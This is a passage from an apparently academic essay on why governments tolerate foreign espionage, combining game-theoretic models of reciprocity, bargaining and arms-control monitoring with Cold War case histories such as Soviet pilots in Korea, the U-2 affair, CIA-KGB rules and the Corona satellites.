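In this model, leaders gain nothing from their own side's spying, because what an officer steals counts only towards the officer's payoff. bin Oslan and Johnson write that letting a spy swim also allows a state to continue its own intelligence gathering, but the leader's payoff contains only α and the loss to foreign spies. Without α, he would reel in every spy he found, even if his own officer were stealing twice as much. Restraint here comes from the value of the relationship, so the model is closer to the Salt Typhoon case, where the United States was protecting a trade truce, than to reciprocity.

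To add reciprocity, suppose the two states are alike and each leader values what his own officer steals at a fraction v of the harm an equal theft would do him. Then 1 − α becomes 1 − α − v in both formulas. A leader with α at 0.3 and v at 0.25 tolerates as much as a leader with α at 0.55 who gets nothing from his spies. A leader who gains modestly from his own spying can therefore be as tolerant as one who gains nothing from it but trades much more.

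A simple model without trade isolates the effect of reciprocity. Two governments spy on each other every year, and each values what it collects at 3 and puts the harm from the other's spying at 2. Both can gain because learning that a neighbour isn't about to attack may be worth more to the listener than secrecy is to the neighbour. When a government catches the other's spies, a mild response earns it nothing, while a harsh one, with mass expulsions and closed consulates, earns it 1 in popularity at home. But the other government then does the same, and from the following year neither has any spies in the other's country.

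A harsh response is worth 1, once. A mild one preserves a net gain of 1 every year from the next year onwards, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. So a mild response pays when δ is at least 0.5. More generally, with G for the value of a state's own spying, L for its losses and H for the immediate reward of retaliating, restraint requires

δ(G − L)/(1 − δ) ≥ H

The threat of a crackdown is believable because a government that has already lost its spies has no reason to leave the other side's alone. The crackdown does not have to be permanent. With δ at 0.6, a government loses about 1.18 from three years without mutual spying, which outweighs the gain in popularity.

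This is easier to sustain than a ban on espionage, which Kapp thought nobody could enforce. Each side only has to avoid overreacting, and everyone can see an overreaction such as a mass expulsion.

Patience has the opposite effect in this game from its effect in "Spies in a Barrel". A far-sighted leader who values his own spying tolerates more foreign spying, because he cares more about the future spying he could lose, while one who mainly values good relations tolerates less, because the harm from foreign spies builds up. Leaders' patience is hard to observe, but the difference suggests that trade and mutual spying are not interchangeable reasons for restraint.

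The condition also fails quickly when the balance shifts. If L rises from 2 to 2.5, a leader with δ at 0.6 retaliates. If L reaches 3, even the most patient leader retaliates. A state whose network collapses, so that G falls to 2, has nothing left to protect. A state's own haul must be worth more to it than the secrets it loses, but this can be true even if its rival gains more from the exchange. That might be how a French minister could envy American surveillance and still tolerate it.

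All of this assumes that both sides will survive to play the next round. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation can't restrain them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Stealing a secret rarely leaves a state unable to retaliate, but a war might.

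### How hidden strength can cause a war

Fearon also provides most of the theory behind the mutual-benefit explanation, although his article is about war in general rather than spying.

War is expensive for everyone. Suppose two states are dividing 100 dollars, and either can start a war that costs each side 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning all 100. War is then worth 30 dollars to each state (half of 100, minus 20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. This raises the question of why they would ever fight.

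Two governments might disagree about who would win a war. If each is certain of victory, each thinks war is worth 80 dollars, and no split of the 100 dollars at stake can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information would arrive at the same odds, so they can disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't, such as the state of its own army or how much it is prepared to suffer.

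States can't just tell each other how strong they are, because a weak state wants its rival to think it is strong. It will make the same claims as a strong state, so the rival will ignore both. Before the First World War, Russia told Germany that it wouldn't tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, and the German foreign secretary dismissed the prospect of Russian "blustering". States can make their warnings more convincing by doing something costly like mobilizing troops, but that can bring war closer. They may also want to hide their strength, because revealing a war plan makes it less likely to work.

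Spying offers a way round this. A stolen readiness report is more believable than an ambassador's speech because it usually wasn't written to impress the people who stole it. Governments exploit this by planting false documents.

A small bargain like Fearon's shows what this could be worth. State A makes a final offer to state B over the same 100 dollars, and war still costs each of them 20. B's army is either strong, with a 70 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30 percent chance, and only B knows which. A strong B will accept no less than 50 dollars, its expected payoff from war (70 minus 20). A weak B will accept 10 (30 minus 20).

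A can play safe by offering 50, which B accepts whether it is weak or strong, or it can offer 10. If B is weak, it accepts 10 and A keeps 90. If B is strong, it fights, and A can expect only 10 from the war. When A believes there's a 60 percent chance that B is weak, the low offer is worth 58 to A on average and the safe one only 50, so A takes the gamble, with a 40 percent chance of an avoidable war.

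If A has a spy who can always tell whether B is strong, A offers 50 to a strong B and 10 to a weak one. B accepts in both cases, so war never happens, and A's average gain rises to 74.

However, B is no better off. With or without the spy, a weak B gets 10 dollars and a strong B expects to end up with 50, so A gets the entire saving from avoiding war. This is partly because A makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and B would probably get some of the saving if the two could haggle. Still, the example shows that spying can prevent a war without giving the target any reason to welcome the spying.

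Spying can even hurt the target without making peace any more likely. Suppose A thinks there's only a 40 percent chance that B is weak. The low offer is then worth just 42 to A on average, so without a spy A plays safe and offers 50, and there is no war. With a perfect spy there is still no war, but a weak B gets 10 dollars instead of 50.

Meirowitz and Sartori find something similar in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, where states choose how much to arm. In the models they examine, states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact military strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This counts against the claim that governments tolerate spying because both sides benefit from openness, since the weaker state may prefer a small risk of war to letting its rival know exactly how weak it is.

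### When a spy's report raises the risk

Real spies make mistakes. Suppose A's spy judges B's strength correctly 80 percent of the time, whether B is strong or weak, and A makes whichever offer then looks better. This is the resulting chance of war:

| A's initial belief that B is weak | No spy | Spy right 80% of the time | Perfect spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 8% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

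In the top row, A would have gambled without the spy, who usually warns it when B is strong. In the bottom row, A would have played safe without him. A report that B is weak raises A's confidence that this is so from 40 percent to about 73 percent, so A makes the low offer, which leads to war if the report is wrong. A keeps using the spy even though he makes war more likely, because on average it gets 58 dollars with him and 50 without.

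A spy's effect on the risk of war therefore depends on what the government would have done without him. He helps to restrain a government inclined to take risks, but he can embolden a cautious one. Mark Fey found similarly "perverse" results in a model where states learn about their relative strength from skirmishes. In that model, information that reduces uncertainty can still make war more likely.

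*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to find out its own military strength in secret, for instance by holding exercises, before its rival makes it an offer. War is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, even though the state learns less often than it would if learning were cheap. At that price, the rival can't tell whether the state is informed, so it may make an uninformed state an offer that suits an informed one, or the reverse. The model concerns a state's knowledge of itself and doesn't apply directly to espionage, but it is a reason not to assume that the chance of war must fall steadily as secrets become easier to discover.

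A state that has seen no ill effects from a rival's spying may be less safe than it thinks. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a state that may or may not have achieved an intelligence breakthrough against its rival. The longer nothing happens, the more confident the rival becomes that nobody is listening, and the more truthful its messages get, which makes them more tempting to exploit. The listening state therefore waits and strikes at an unpredictable moment, which reveals the breakthrough.

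In these bargains, information changes what a state believes about a war but not its chances of winning. Spying often changes both, because it also finds targets. Fearon shows why a large advantage from striking first is dangerous. In his basic example, where each side has an even chance in a war that costs each of them 20 dollars, any split of the 100 dollars at stake between 30–70 and 70–30 is safe. If each side would win 65 percent of the time by attacking first, neither will accept less than 45 dollars, so only splits between 45–55 and 55–45 are safe. If striking first raises the chance of winning to 75 percent, each side needs at least 55 dollars, and no split gives both that much.

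If spies on both sides find good targets for their governments, they could therefore destroy a peace that better knowledge of each other's strength would have protected. If only A has such targets, and would win 75 percent of the time by striking first while B gains no advantage from doing so, peace is still possible, but A has to receive at least 55. The old even split is no longer safe, and B has to give up more because of A's intelligence. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough on its own to make leaders go to war. He thinks it more likely that the advantage leaves less room for a deal when something else is already going wrong.

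Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is his example of how one side's better information can contribute to war. Japan's intelligence service had given its commanders a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The Russians thought they would almost certainly win and refused to make serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake by saying that its army was better than they thought, because they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. If Russia's spies had been as good as Japan's, the two governments might have agreed on the odds and reached a compromise.

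Preventive war can happen even when both sides know everything. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 a year for ever, the discount factor δ is 0.9 and war costs B 1. A would win a war 30 percent of the time this year, but 80 percent of the time from next year. Fighting now is worth 6 to B (70 percent of a total value of 10, minus the cost of war). If B waits, A can offer it the whole territory this year, but will demand 90 percent every year after that, since B will be too weak to refuse. Waiting is worth only 1.9 to B, so B attacks.

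A would like to promise to be generous later, but nobody can hold it to such a promise. In Fearon's notation, with p₁ and p₂ for A's chances of winning now and later and c for B's costs, B attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

B fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. Spying can't solve this problem when both sides already know p₂. It matters only if B is mistaken about p₂, in which case its findings may either prompt an attack or remove the reason for one.

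### Watching that reassures and exposes

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model monitoring that both reassures the state doing it and exposes the state being watched. Two states could save a great deal of money by agreeing to limit weapons, yet they rarely do. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain this, because a state that intends to comply could open its bases to inspection. But inspectors who can tell that a base has no forbidden missiles can usually also see how to attack it. A workable deal must let the rival see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

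Ordinary spying comes into the model as the checking that a state can do without the other's help, through agents, intercepted messages and pictures taken from above. Where that is good enough, no inspectors are necessary. In the model, a state that cheats has a chance λ in each period of finishing its secret weapons programme, at a cost k, and its rival has a chance τ of detecting an unfinished one. S is the most that the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, and G is how much the cheat would gain from the weapons. A deal without inspections works when

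δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

If δ is 0.9, S is 1, G is 5, k is 0.1 and λ is 0.1, spies have to catch a cheat at least 32 percent of the time in each period. If the programme can move faster, so that λ is 0.2, and nothing else changes, they have to catch a cheat 86 percent of the time. Spies who are good enough to support a limit on something slow and bulky may therefore be nowhere near good enough to support one on something a state can build quickly in an ordinary-looking building. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons.

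They find the same pattern in history. The most successful arms agreement between the world wars covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have needed because it feared revealing how weak its forces were. Most American–Soviet agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

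Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, according to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections were therefore never thorough enough to convince the world that the programmes had stopped, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003.

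Their model takes spying as given and covers only how much more a state should reveal. But a spy at an air base sees much the same hangars as an inspector, and a government that could tighten its security faces a similar choice about how much to let him see. The choice is easier if the government keeps its other secrets elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning them into bombs. Production takes place in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, whereas a state could assemble weapons at almost any military base. A foreign agent watching the plants learns little except whether the state is keeping its word, but one who has to search the bases will learn a great deal else.

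The harm a spy can do also depends on the kind of government. In a country with a free press and civilian-owned nuclear plants, a foreigner who looks round a plant learns little that he couldn't have read in a newspaper. Where the army runs the plants and also keeps the regime in power, he might find out which officers are disloyal. We therefore expect closed governments to work harder at keeping spies out, even when they are honouring their agreements. This needn't make them harsher towards the state that sent the spies.

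## Case histories: how governments handled spying they had discovered

Models rely on assumptions about what leaders knew and wanted. Archives sometimes record this directly, including what a government had found out about a rival and what it feared would happen if it spoke up. But the best-documented case of two rivals hiding the same secret is an air war, so it tests the deniability explanation for spying only indirectly. Records of how governments handled spying are thinner, and some of the evidence comes from retired intelligence officers who spoke to reporters.

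### Soviet pilots over Korea

Austin Carson's theory, the main source of the deniability explanation, concerns states that secretly join somebody else's war. A rival great power's intelligence services usually find out, but the intervening state can still keep its role from the public on both sides, or at least refuse to admit it. This matters because hawkish voters and politicians can push leaders into a bigger war than either government wants.

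A government that tries to hide its part in a war also shows its rival that it is serious enough to fight but restrained enough to avoid an open provocation, as Winter-Levy (2019) explains in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*. The rival can then publish what it knows or say nothing, and it says nothing if it also wants the war to stay small. Carson calls this collusion, though the two governments need never discuss it.

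His main example is Korea. Stalin had promised Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union would handle the air war if China sent troops to save North Korea. By 10 October 1950 Stalin had changed his mind, because he feared American bombers and didn't want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991). Instead he sent regiments of new MiG-15 fighters to bases in Manchuria, just across the border, and they began combat patrols in November.

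The aircraft had North Korean markings and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms. The pilots were supposed to speak Korean over the radio, which few of them knew, so each carried a list of stock phrases spelled in Cyrillic letters. The lists were useless in a dogfight, and commanders gradually relaxed the rules. But throughout the war, pilots had to stay over Communist-held territory and away from the Yellow Sea, where the other side might have captured them. When Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh ejected over UN-held ground in May 1951, he shot himself to avoid capture.

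In January 1951, American eavesdroppers noticed a Soviet-run network of radio stations in North Korea and Manchuria. By the end of March they had heard ground controllers directing fighters in excellent Russian, with an urgency unlike that of training. Analysts considered this the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots. The CIA's *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951) also predicted that Moscow would go no further than protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

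In July 1952, the CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* put the Chinese share of the fighting that spring at only about 10 percent. The U.S. State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an estimate from the same month, described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. American analysts thought Moscow believed it could safely send more aircraft to fight over North Korea, but not over UN-held territory, where it would run a grave risk of global war. Carson's theory requires this kind of understanding, in which each side can tell roughly where the other means to stop.

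Washington and Moscow both publicly denied the Soviet role in the Korean air war. Paul Nitze, who headed policy planning at the State Department, later explained that if Washington had disclosed the facts "the American public would demand retaliation", and the government did not want a war with the Soviets. The Korean War Educator, a website that quotes him, adds that the Russian public learned only that the dead pilots had been on a "special mission". By one estimate 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews, served in the air war, and they took part in every major air battle until the spring of 1953.

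The evidence that Washington knew of the Soviet role and kept quiet is very strong. The evidence about why is somewhat weaker, since Nitze was explaining the decision afterwards. The government may also have wanted to protect its eavesdropping, because publishing the intercepts would have shown the Soviets how much the Americans could hear. This was probably a minor reason, since Washington could have revealed the Soviet role without mentioning the intercepts. American pilots heard Russian voices every day, as many of them told a writer published in The Washington Times (2003).

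The secret also leaked. An American reporter confirmed the Soviet presence in 1951. Two months after the armistice, the commander of the US Fifth Air Force said in Seoul that whole formations of Russian-manned jets had fought his own, according to The Press' *Soviet Pilots in Korea* (1953). His remarks caused no crisis, perhaps because there was no longer a war to widen, or perhaps because Washington had overestimated how angry the public would be.

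### From pilots to spies

The Soviet pilots were engaged in covert action to shoot down American bombers, and admitting it risked war between two nuclear powers. The public doesn't usually demand war over stolen files, so the deniability explanation has to be more modest for espionage. It would be that publicity pushes a government into sanctions or mass expulsions it would rather avoid, which Carson's cases don't test.

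A government's silence is also harder to interpret when it has discovered a human spy. Its security service may keep quiet for years so that it can watch him to identify his contacts, feed him false documents or protect the informant who gave him away, even if it cares nothing for relations with the state he works for.

Carson's theory has limits even for wars. He studied sixteen interventions in four wars, and John Schuessler, writing in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), finds that the theory was right about both the decision and the reasons for it in twelve of them. Schuessler thinks it works because the stakes were moderate, so that the great powers cared enough to get involved but could accept losing. If losing would be as bad as a wider war, a government has much less reason to keep the fighting small, and he doubts that the theory would apply to a US-China war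 over Taiwan.

Another reviewer, Jessica Weeks, points out that silence can also hurt a leader, because voters who don't know what he is doing may think he is doing nothing. Truman was largely safe from this in Korea, where American troops were fighting openly. A president who quietly lets a foreign spy ring go has no such public action to point to if the story comes out. Carson agreed that his book had neglected this cost of secrecy.

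### Eisenhower admits the flights

Soviet radar had tracked American U-2 spy flights since 1956. Moscow protested, but Nikita Khrushchev still toured the United States in 1959 and agreed to a summit in Paris. After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, Washington at first said that a weather plane had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive in Soviet custody, but said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower hadn't known about the flight. Eisenhower gave up that deniability by accepting responsibility.

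After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May 1960, Khrushchev suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower could have accepted this and blamed a subordinate, but on 11 May he took responsibility himself. At the Paris summit, Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower offered only to end the flights, and the summit collapsed.

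The Soviet government had put up with American U-2 flights for nearly four years before Eisenhower admitted to them in 1960, which seems to support the deniability explanation. But by then Khrushchev also had the wreckage and a live pilot, Francis Gary Powers. He had publicized the affair himself, which a leader worried about public pressure would be unlikely to do, and he may already have despaired of getting concessions on Berlin. The admission probably made it harder for him to carry on as normal, though it's impossible to say how much harder. Even then the two countries kept their embassies open, and in 1962 they exchanged Powers for a Soviet spy. By that time satellites were taking over from the U-2 flights.

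### Deniable in name only

Many secret operations are known to the people they are meant to deceive, which raises the question of what deniability achieves. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that plausible deniability barely existed even during the Cold War. In 1948 American officials defined covert operations as ones whose sponsorship the government could plausibly disclaim. Yet before Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, several mainstream newspapers had reported that the CIA was training them. President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the people running Britain's secret war against his interests in Yemen.

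In 1964 British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove that Britain was behind it, and "deniable" if there was a good deal of evidence but ministers could still deny British involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. Cormac and Aldrich conclude that the common feature of these operations is that the sponsor doesn't acknowledge them, whether or not people know about them.

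This weakens the claim that deniability works by keeping people ignorant, but not the narrower claim that it gives both sides room to back down. If a sponsor openly admits an act and says it would do it again, the target has to respond or be seen to accept it. If the sponsor denies it, however feebly, the target can call the evidence inconclusive or let the matter drop. In February 2018 dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria, and Cormac and Aldrich think that the lack of official acknowledgement helped defuse a potential crisis. Shulsky (2019), in a review of Carson's *Secret Wars*, observes that leaving such acts unacknowledged gives both leaderships room to manoeuvre.

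Governments sometimes want the target of a covert operation to know about it. In 1980 Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was arming the Afghan resistance, partly because a denial would have given Moscow less reason to seek a political settlement. Spying is different, since a government seldom gains from letting the target know about it. Once the target has found out, a denial mainly helps the two governments get on with other business.

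It is still unclear why a denial that nobody believes matters. Dan Reiter, another of Carson's reviewers, thinks the explanation lies in how people behave when they agree to ignore something embarrassing, and that nobody has yet worked it out properly. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, looks for an explanation in the stories about security threats that governments tell the audiences who keep them in power.

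### The rules between the CIA and the KGB

The way the CIA and the KGB, the Soviet security service, treated each other's officers is better evidence for reciprocity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Honor Among Spies* (1996), they had an unwritten agreement not to kill each other's spies or put them on trial. Each side would deport those it caught, usually fast and often quietly, and leave retired officers alone when they travelled. In SPYSCAPE's *Moscow Rules*, Jack Devine, a former senior CIA officer, also lists a ban on physical attacks first among the rules.

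The agreement protected professional officers but not the people they recruited. The Soviet Union executed several of its own citizens for working for the CIA, and the CIA could not prevent it.

The CIA and KGB met secretly when either thought the other had gone "out of bounds", according to The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels*. After gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA station chief in Athens, in 1975, CIA officers met the KGB in Vienna to ask whether it had been involved and to warn that they wouldn't tolerate it. The senior KGB officer was angry at the suggestion, and the killers turned out to be terrorists. The Soviets also had complaints, because they believed that the Americans were drugging and kidnapping their officers, one of whom had died in Peru.

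By 1989 the two headquarters had a secure telephone line, and by 1990 they were discussing cuts in their operations against each other, steps they took only as the Cold War was ending.

Most of the sources for these meetings are unnamed former officials, and retired spies may like to make their profession sound more honourable than it was. But there are also cases where one side broke the agreement and the other objected. In 1996 the FBI arrested Vladimir Galkin when he arrived in the United States. Galkin was a retired KGB officer who had once directed an operation to steal American antimissile technology. The Russian Foreign Ministry reminded Washington of the agreement, the CIA and the State Department also disagreed with the FBI, and prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks.

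The American agencies disagreed much as the reciprocity explanation predicts. The CIA had many current and former officers whom Moscow could arrest in return, and the State Department had an embassy there to worry about. The FBI's job was to catch spies in the United States, so it had far less to lose from retaliation.

Moscow did retaliate in an earlier case. In August 1986 the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov for spying. He was a Soviet employee of the United Nations and had no diplomatic immunity. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. Both men were home by early October, and Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Iceland less than two weeks later.

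Meanwhile Washington had ordered 25 members of the Soviet mission to the UN to leave. Moscow expelled five American diplomats, and Washington expelled 55 more Soviet diplomats. Moscow then expelled another five Americans and withdrew about 260 Soviet employees from American missions, after which both governments stopped retaliating.

That suggests each side knew how much the other could hurt it. But the agreement mainly covered what happened to individual officers. It helps explain why a captured spy with a diplomatic passport is soon sent home, though it does much less to explain why his government escapes sanctions.

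### The theft of the atomic bomb

The loss of atomic bomb secrets is a harder test of all three explanations because it was so large. In the 1940s Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, each supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core to start a chain reaction. Getting the design from two sources reassured the Soviets that the FBI hadn't planted it.

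Other agents handed over plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, a tiny sample of uranium-235 and part of a bomb's triggering mechanism. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design.

The historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet Union two to three years in building an atomic bomb. Michael Gordin, another historian, is less sure, because Soviet scientists checked all the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved little time. He accepts, though, that the data spared them a great deal of uncertainty. They had also learned which methods were worth trying from an official American report published in August 1945. Holloway's figure is a judgement, but a reasonable one, since checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one.

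Getting the bomb even a year or two sooner may have mattered a great deal. Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 and agreed to it in 1950. Some historians believe he changed his mind partly because he expected the bomb to deter the Americans from intervening.

The American government learned of Soviet atomic spying in stages. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with papers that exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the atomic project. The case became public the following February. The Americans discovered how serious the losses were only in 1949, when codebreakers working on old Soviet cables identified Klaus Fuchs, another physicist on the project. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after the Soviet Union had built its own bomb.

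Britain sentenced May to ten years in prison and Fuchs to fourteen. In the United States, Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold, got thirty years, and David Greenglass, a machinist on the project, got fifteen. Greenglass testified against his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, and the government executed them in June 1953. Hall didn't confess when the FBI questioned him, and the government let him go because it wouldn't reveal the decoded cables in court.

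The Truman administration did not attack the Soviet Union, break off relations or impose sanctions over the theft of atomic secrets. Prosecutors indicted a Soviet vice-consul along with the Rosenbergs, but he had left the country in 1946. The Soviet government said that it had never heard of Klaus Fuchs.

None of the three main explanations fits this restraint well. If reciprocity explained it, the United States should have hit back hard, because it had hardly any agents in the Soviet Union to protect and had just lost its most valuable secret. Mutual benefit fits no better, since few American officials can have felt safer because Stalin had the bomb. Deniability also fits poorly, because Moscow's denial of any part in the theft cannot have made much difference when the newspapers were full of Soviet spies. The theft was one of the most famous crimes in the world, and the judge who sentenced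 the Rosenbergs blamed them for the Korean War and its casualties, but Washington still did not punish Moscow.

Truman had few good ways to respond, and none would have recovered the design. The two countries traded little, and Washington already restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. They no longer had consulates in each other's territory after a 1948 quarrel over a Soviet schoolteacher who refused to go home. Closing the embassies would have deprived Washington of its best vantage point in a very closed country. A war would have exposed Western Europe to the Soviet army, and soon to Soviet atomic bombs.

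The United States showed little tolerance here, if tolerance means choosing a small response when a larger one would have been worthwhile. It was already opposing the Soviet Union by most means short of war, and it answered the Soviet bomb by building more powerful ones. It did show a little restraint, since it could have protested more strongly through diplomatic channels. But it had so little left to withhold from the Soviet Union that we cannot learn much from this case about why other targets of spying hold back.

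Washington treated Britain differently. Fuchs had come to the Manhattan Project with the British team, and British vetting had failed to catch him. When he was arrested, the two governments were negotiating to restore the cooperation on atomic weapons that Congress had cut off in 1946. The talks collapsed, and Britain went on building its bomb alone, although it had not stolen any secrets.

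## Case histories: when spying calmed a rivalry and when it alarmed one

To support the mutual-benefit explanation, we need a case in which, unlike that of the atomic spies, spying made war less likely and the target tolerated it for that reason. The most promising case began in August 1960, when an American satellite returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union.

### Counting missiles from orbit

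In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on an intercontinental ballistic missile. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but the flights were illegal and he had kept them secret even from most of Congress. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, describes how members of Congress distrusted CIA estimates whose source nobody would name, and kept defence spending high. Secrecy spared both governments a public quarrel over the flights, but it also meant that the photographs could reassure only the few people who knew about them.

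People inside that circle were also guessing a lot. According to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the intelligence agencies agreed in August 1960 that they had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building ICBMs. They could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range. They reasoned from what Soviet generals probably wanted and how Soviet factories usually worked, sketched three possible programmes, and disagreed about which was closest to the truth. The Army's intelligence chief objected that finding so little was itself evidence, and that dismissing it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

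The satellites, which the CIA called Corona, failed on their first twelve missions. Each was meant to photograph the ground and drop the film in a capsule, which a plane had to catch in mid-air as it parachuted down. The programme's cover story was scientific research. The first photographs came back on 19 August 1960, and in September 1961 US intelligence agencies issued a new estimate of Soviet long-range missiles. The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 below come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised figures from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

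| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | In 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Agreed estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The new estimate held up well. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) put the Soviet force at 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963. If anything, the 1961 figure was still too high, since Muszyński-Sulima writes that by 1962 the agencies had found only six ICBMs in the Soviet Union.

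Satellites deserve only part of the credit. According to Gresham, writing in a popular history magazine, some of the material for the September estimate came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States. Roswell Gilpatric, then deputy secretary of defence, told the broadcaster WGBH that he and his colleagues had decided by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. The Army and Navy had also made much more accurate estimates than the Air Force from the same poor evidence, so some of the exaggeration came from wishful or fearful thinking that a better look at the evidence might have corrected.

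In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told a group of educators in Nashville that space photography alone had been worth ten times the cost of the whole space programme, because "tonight we know how many missiles the enemy has". He added that American guesses had been far off, and that the country had been building things and harbouring fears it didn't need. This was an unusually clear statement from a national leader that spying on a rival had made him less afraid of it.

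Satellite photographs also helped during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers could see from them that Moscow's allies in Eastern Europe had made no significant preparations for war. Muszyński-Sulima, following the historian Ernest May, thinks this steadied the advisers. But a week earlier, photographs from a U-2 over Cuba had started the crisis by revealing the Soviet missiles there.

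### What the photographs didn't settle

Johnson was right about the fears, but less so about the building. By 1964, Muszyński-Sulima writes, the United States had more than 800 ICBMs and knew that the Soviet Union had at most 197. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had built many of the American missiles after learning they were ahead. Better intelligence may still have kept the total down, since the general who commanded the American bombers and missiles had wanted some 10,000 of the newest missile, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built.

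The photographs were less reassuring to American allies such as West Germany. They made analysts more confident in their earlier estimate that the Soviet Union had roughly 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe.

The same pictures showed where the launch sites were and that they were not hardened against a nuclear blast. The analysts concluded that the small Soviet ICBM force was only a limited threat to American nuclear forces. In early September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen drafted a plan for a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's bombers and missiles, which was conceivable only because there were so few targets. Kennedy asked his commanders about a first strike that month but took the idea no further. The disappearance of the missile gap therefore had a mixed effect on the risk of war. It removed one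 reason for the United States to strike first, the fear of falling hopelessly behind, but added another, the chance to destroy the Soviet force while it was still small.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that satellite intelligence ended serious American talk of preventive war. This is probably true of talk driven by fear of Soviet superiority, which had led some American generals to favour attacking early. But Kaysen's plan suggests that opportunity can also lead a state to consider attacking first. Kennedy held back partly because even a handful of surviving Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities.

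Khrushchev had used boasts about his missiles to put pressure on the West over Berlin. On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric announced in a speech at Hot Springs, Virginia, that the United States was well ahead. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he linked the speech to Berlin and to talks with the NATO allies. Some historians think that losing this bluff helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba in 1962. The Soviet Union then rapidly built up its missile force, and by October 1972 it had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a declassified American study posted by The Black Vault.

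The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American analysts in the 1960s generally underestimated the later growth of Soviet strategic forces, though their near-term forecasts were better. Analysts could count existing silos in satellite images, but the images couldn't show how many the Politburo would order five years later.

The missile gap is therefore good evidence that spying can reduce the spying state's fears, but it does little to show that the target gains too. Exposure made the Soviet Union look weaker than it had pretended to be, which in game theory is a reason for a weak state to prefer secrecy. Most Russian archives on Soviet satellites are still closed, so nobody can say how much Moscow was reassured by its own pictures of America.

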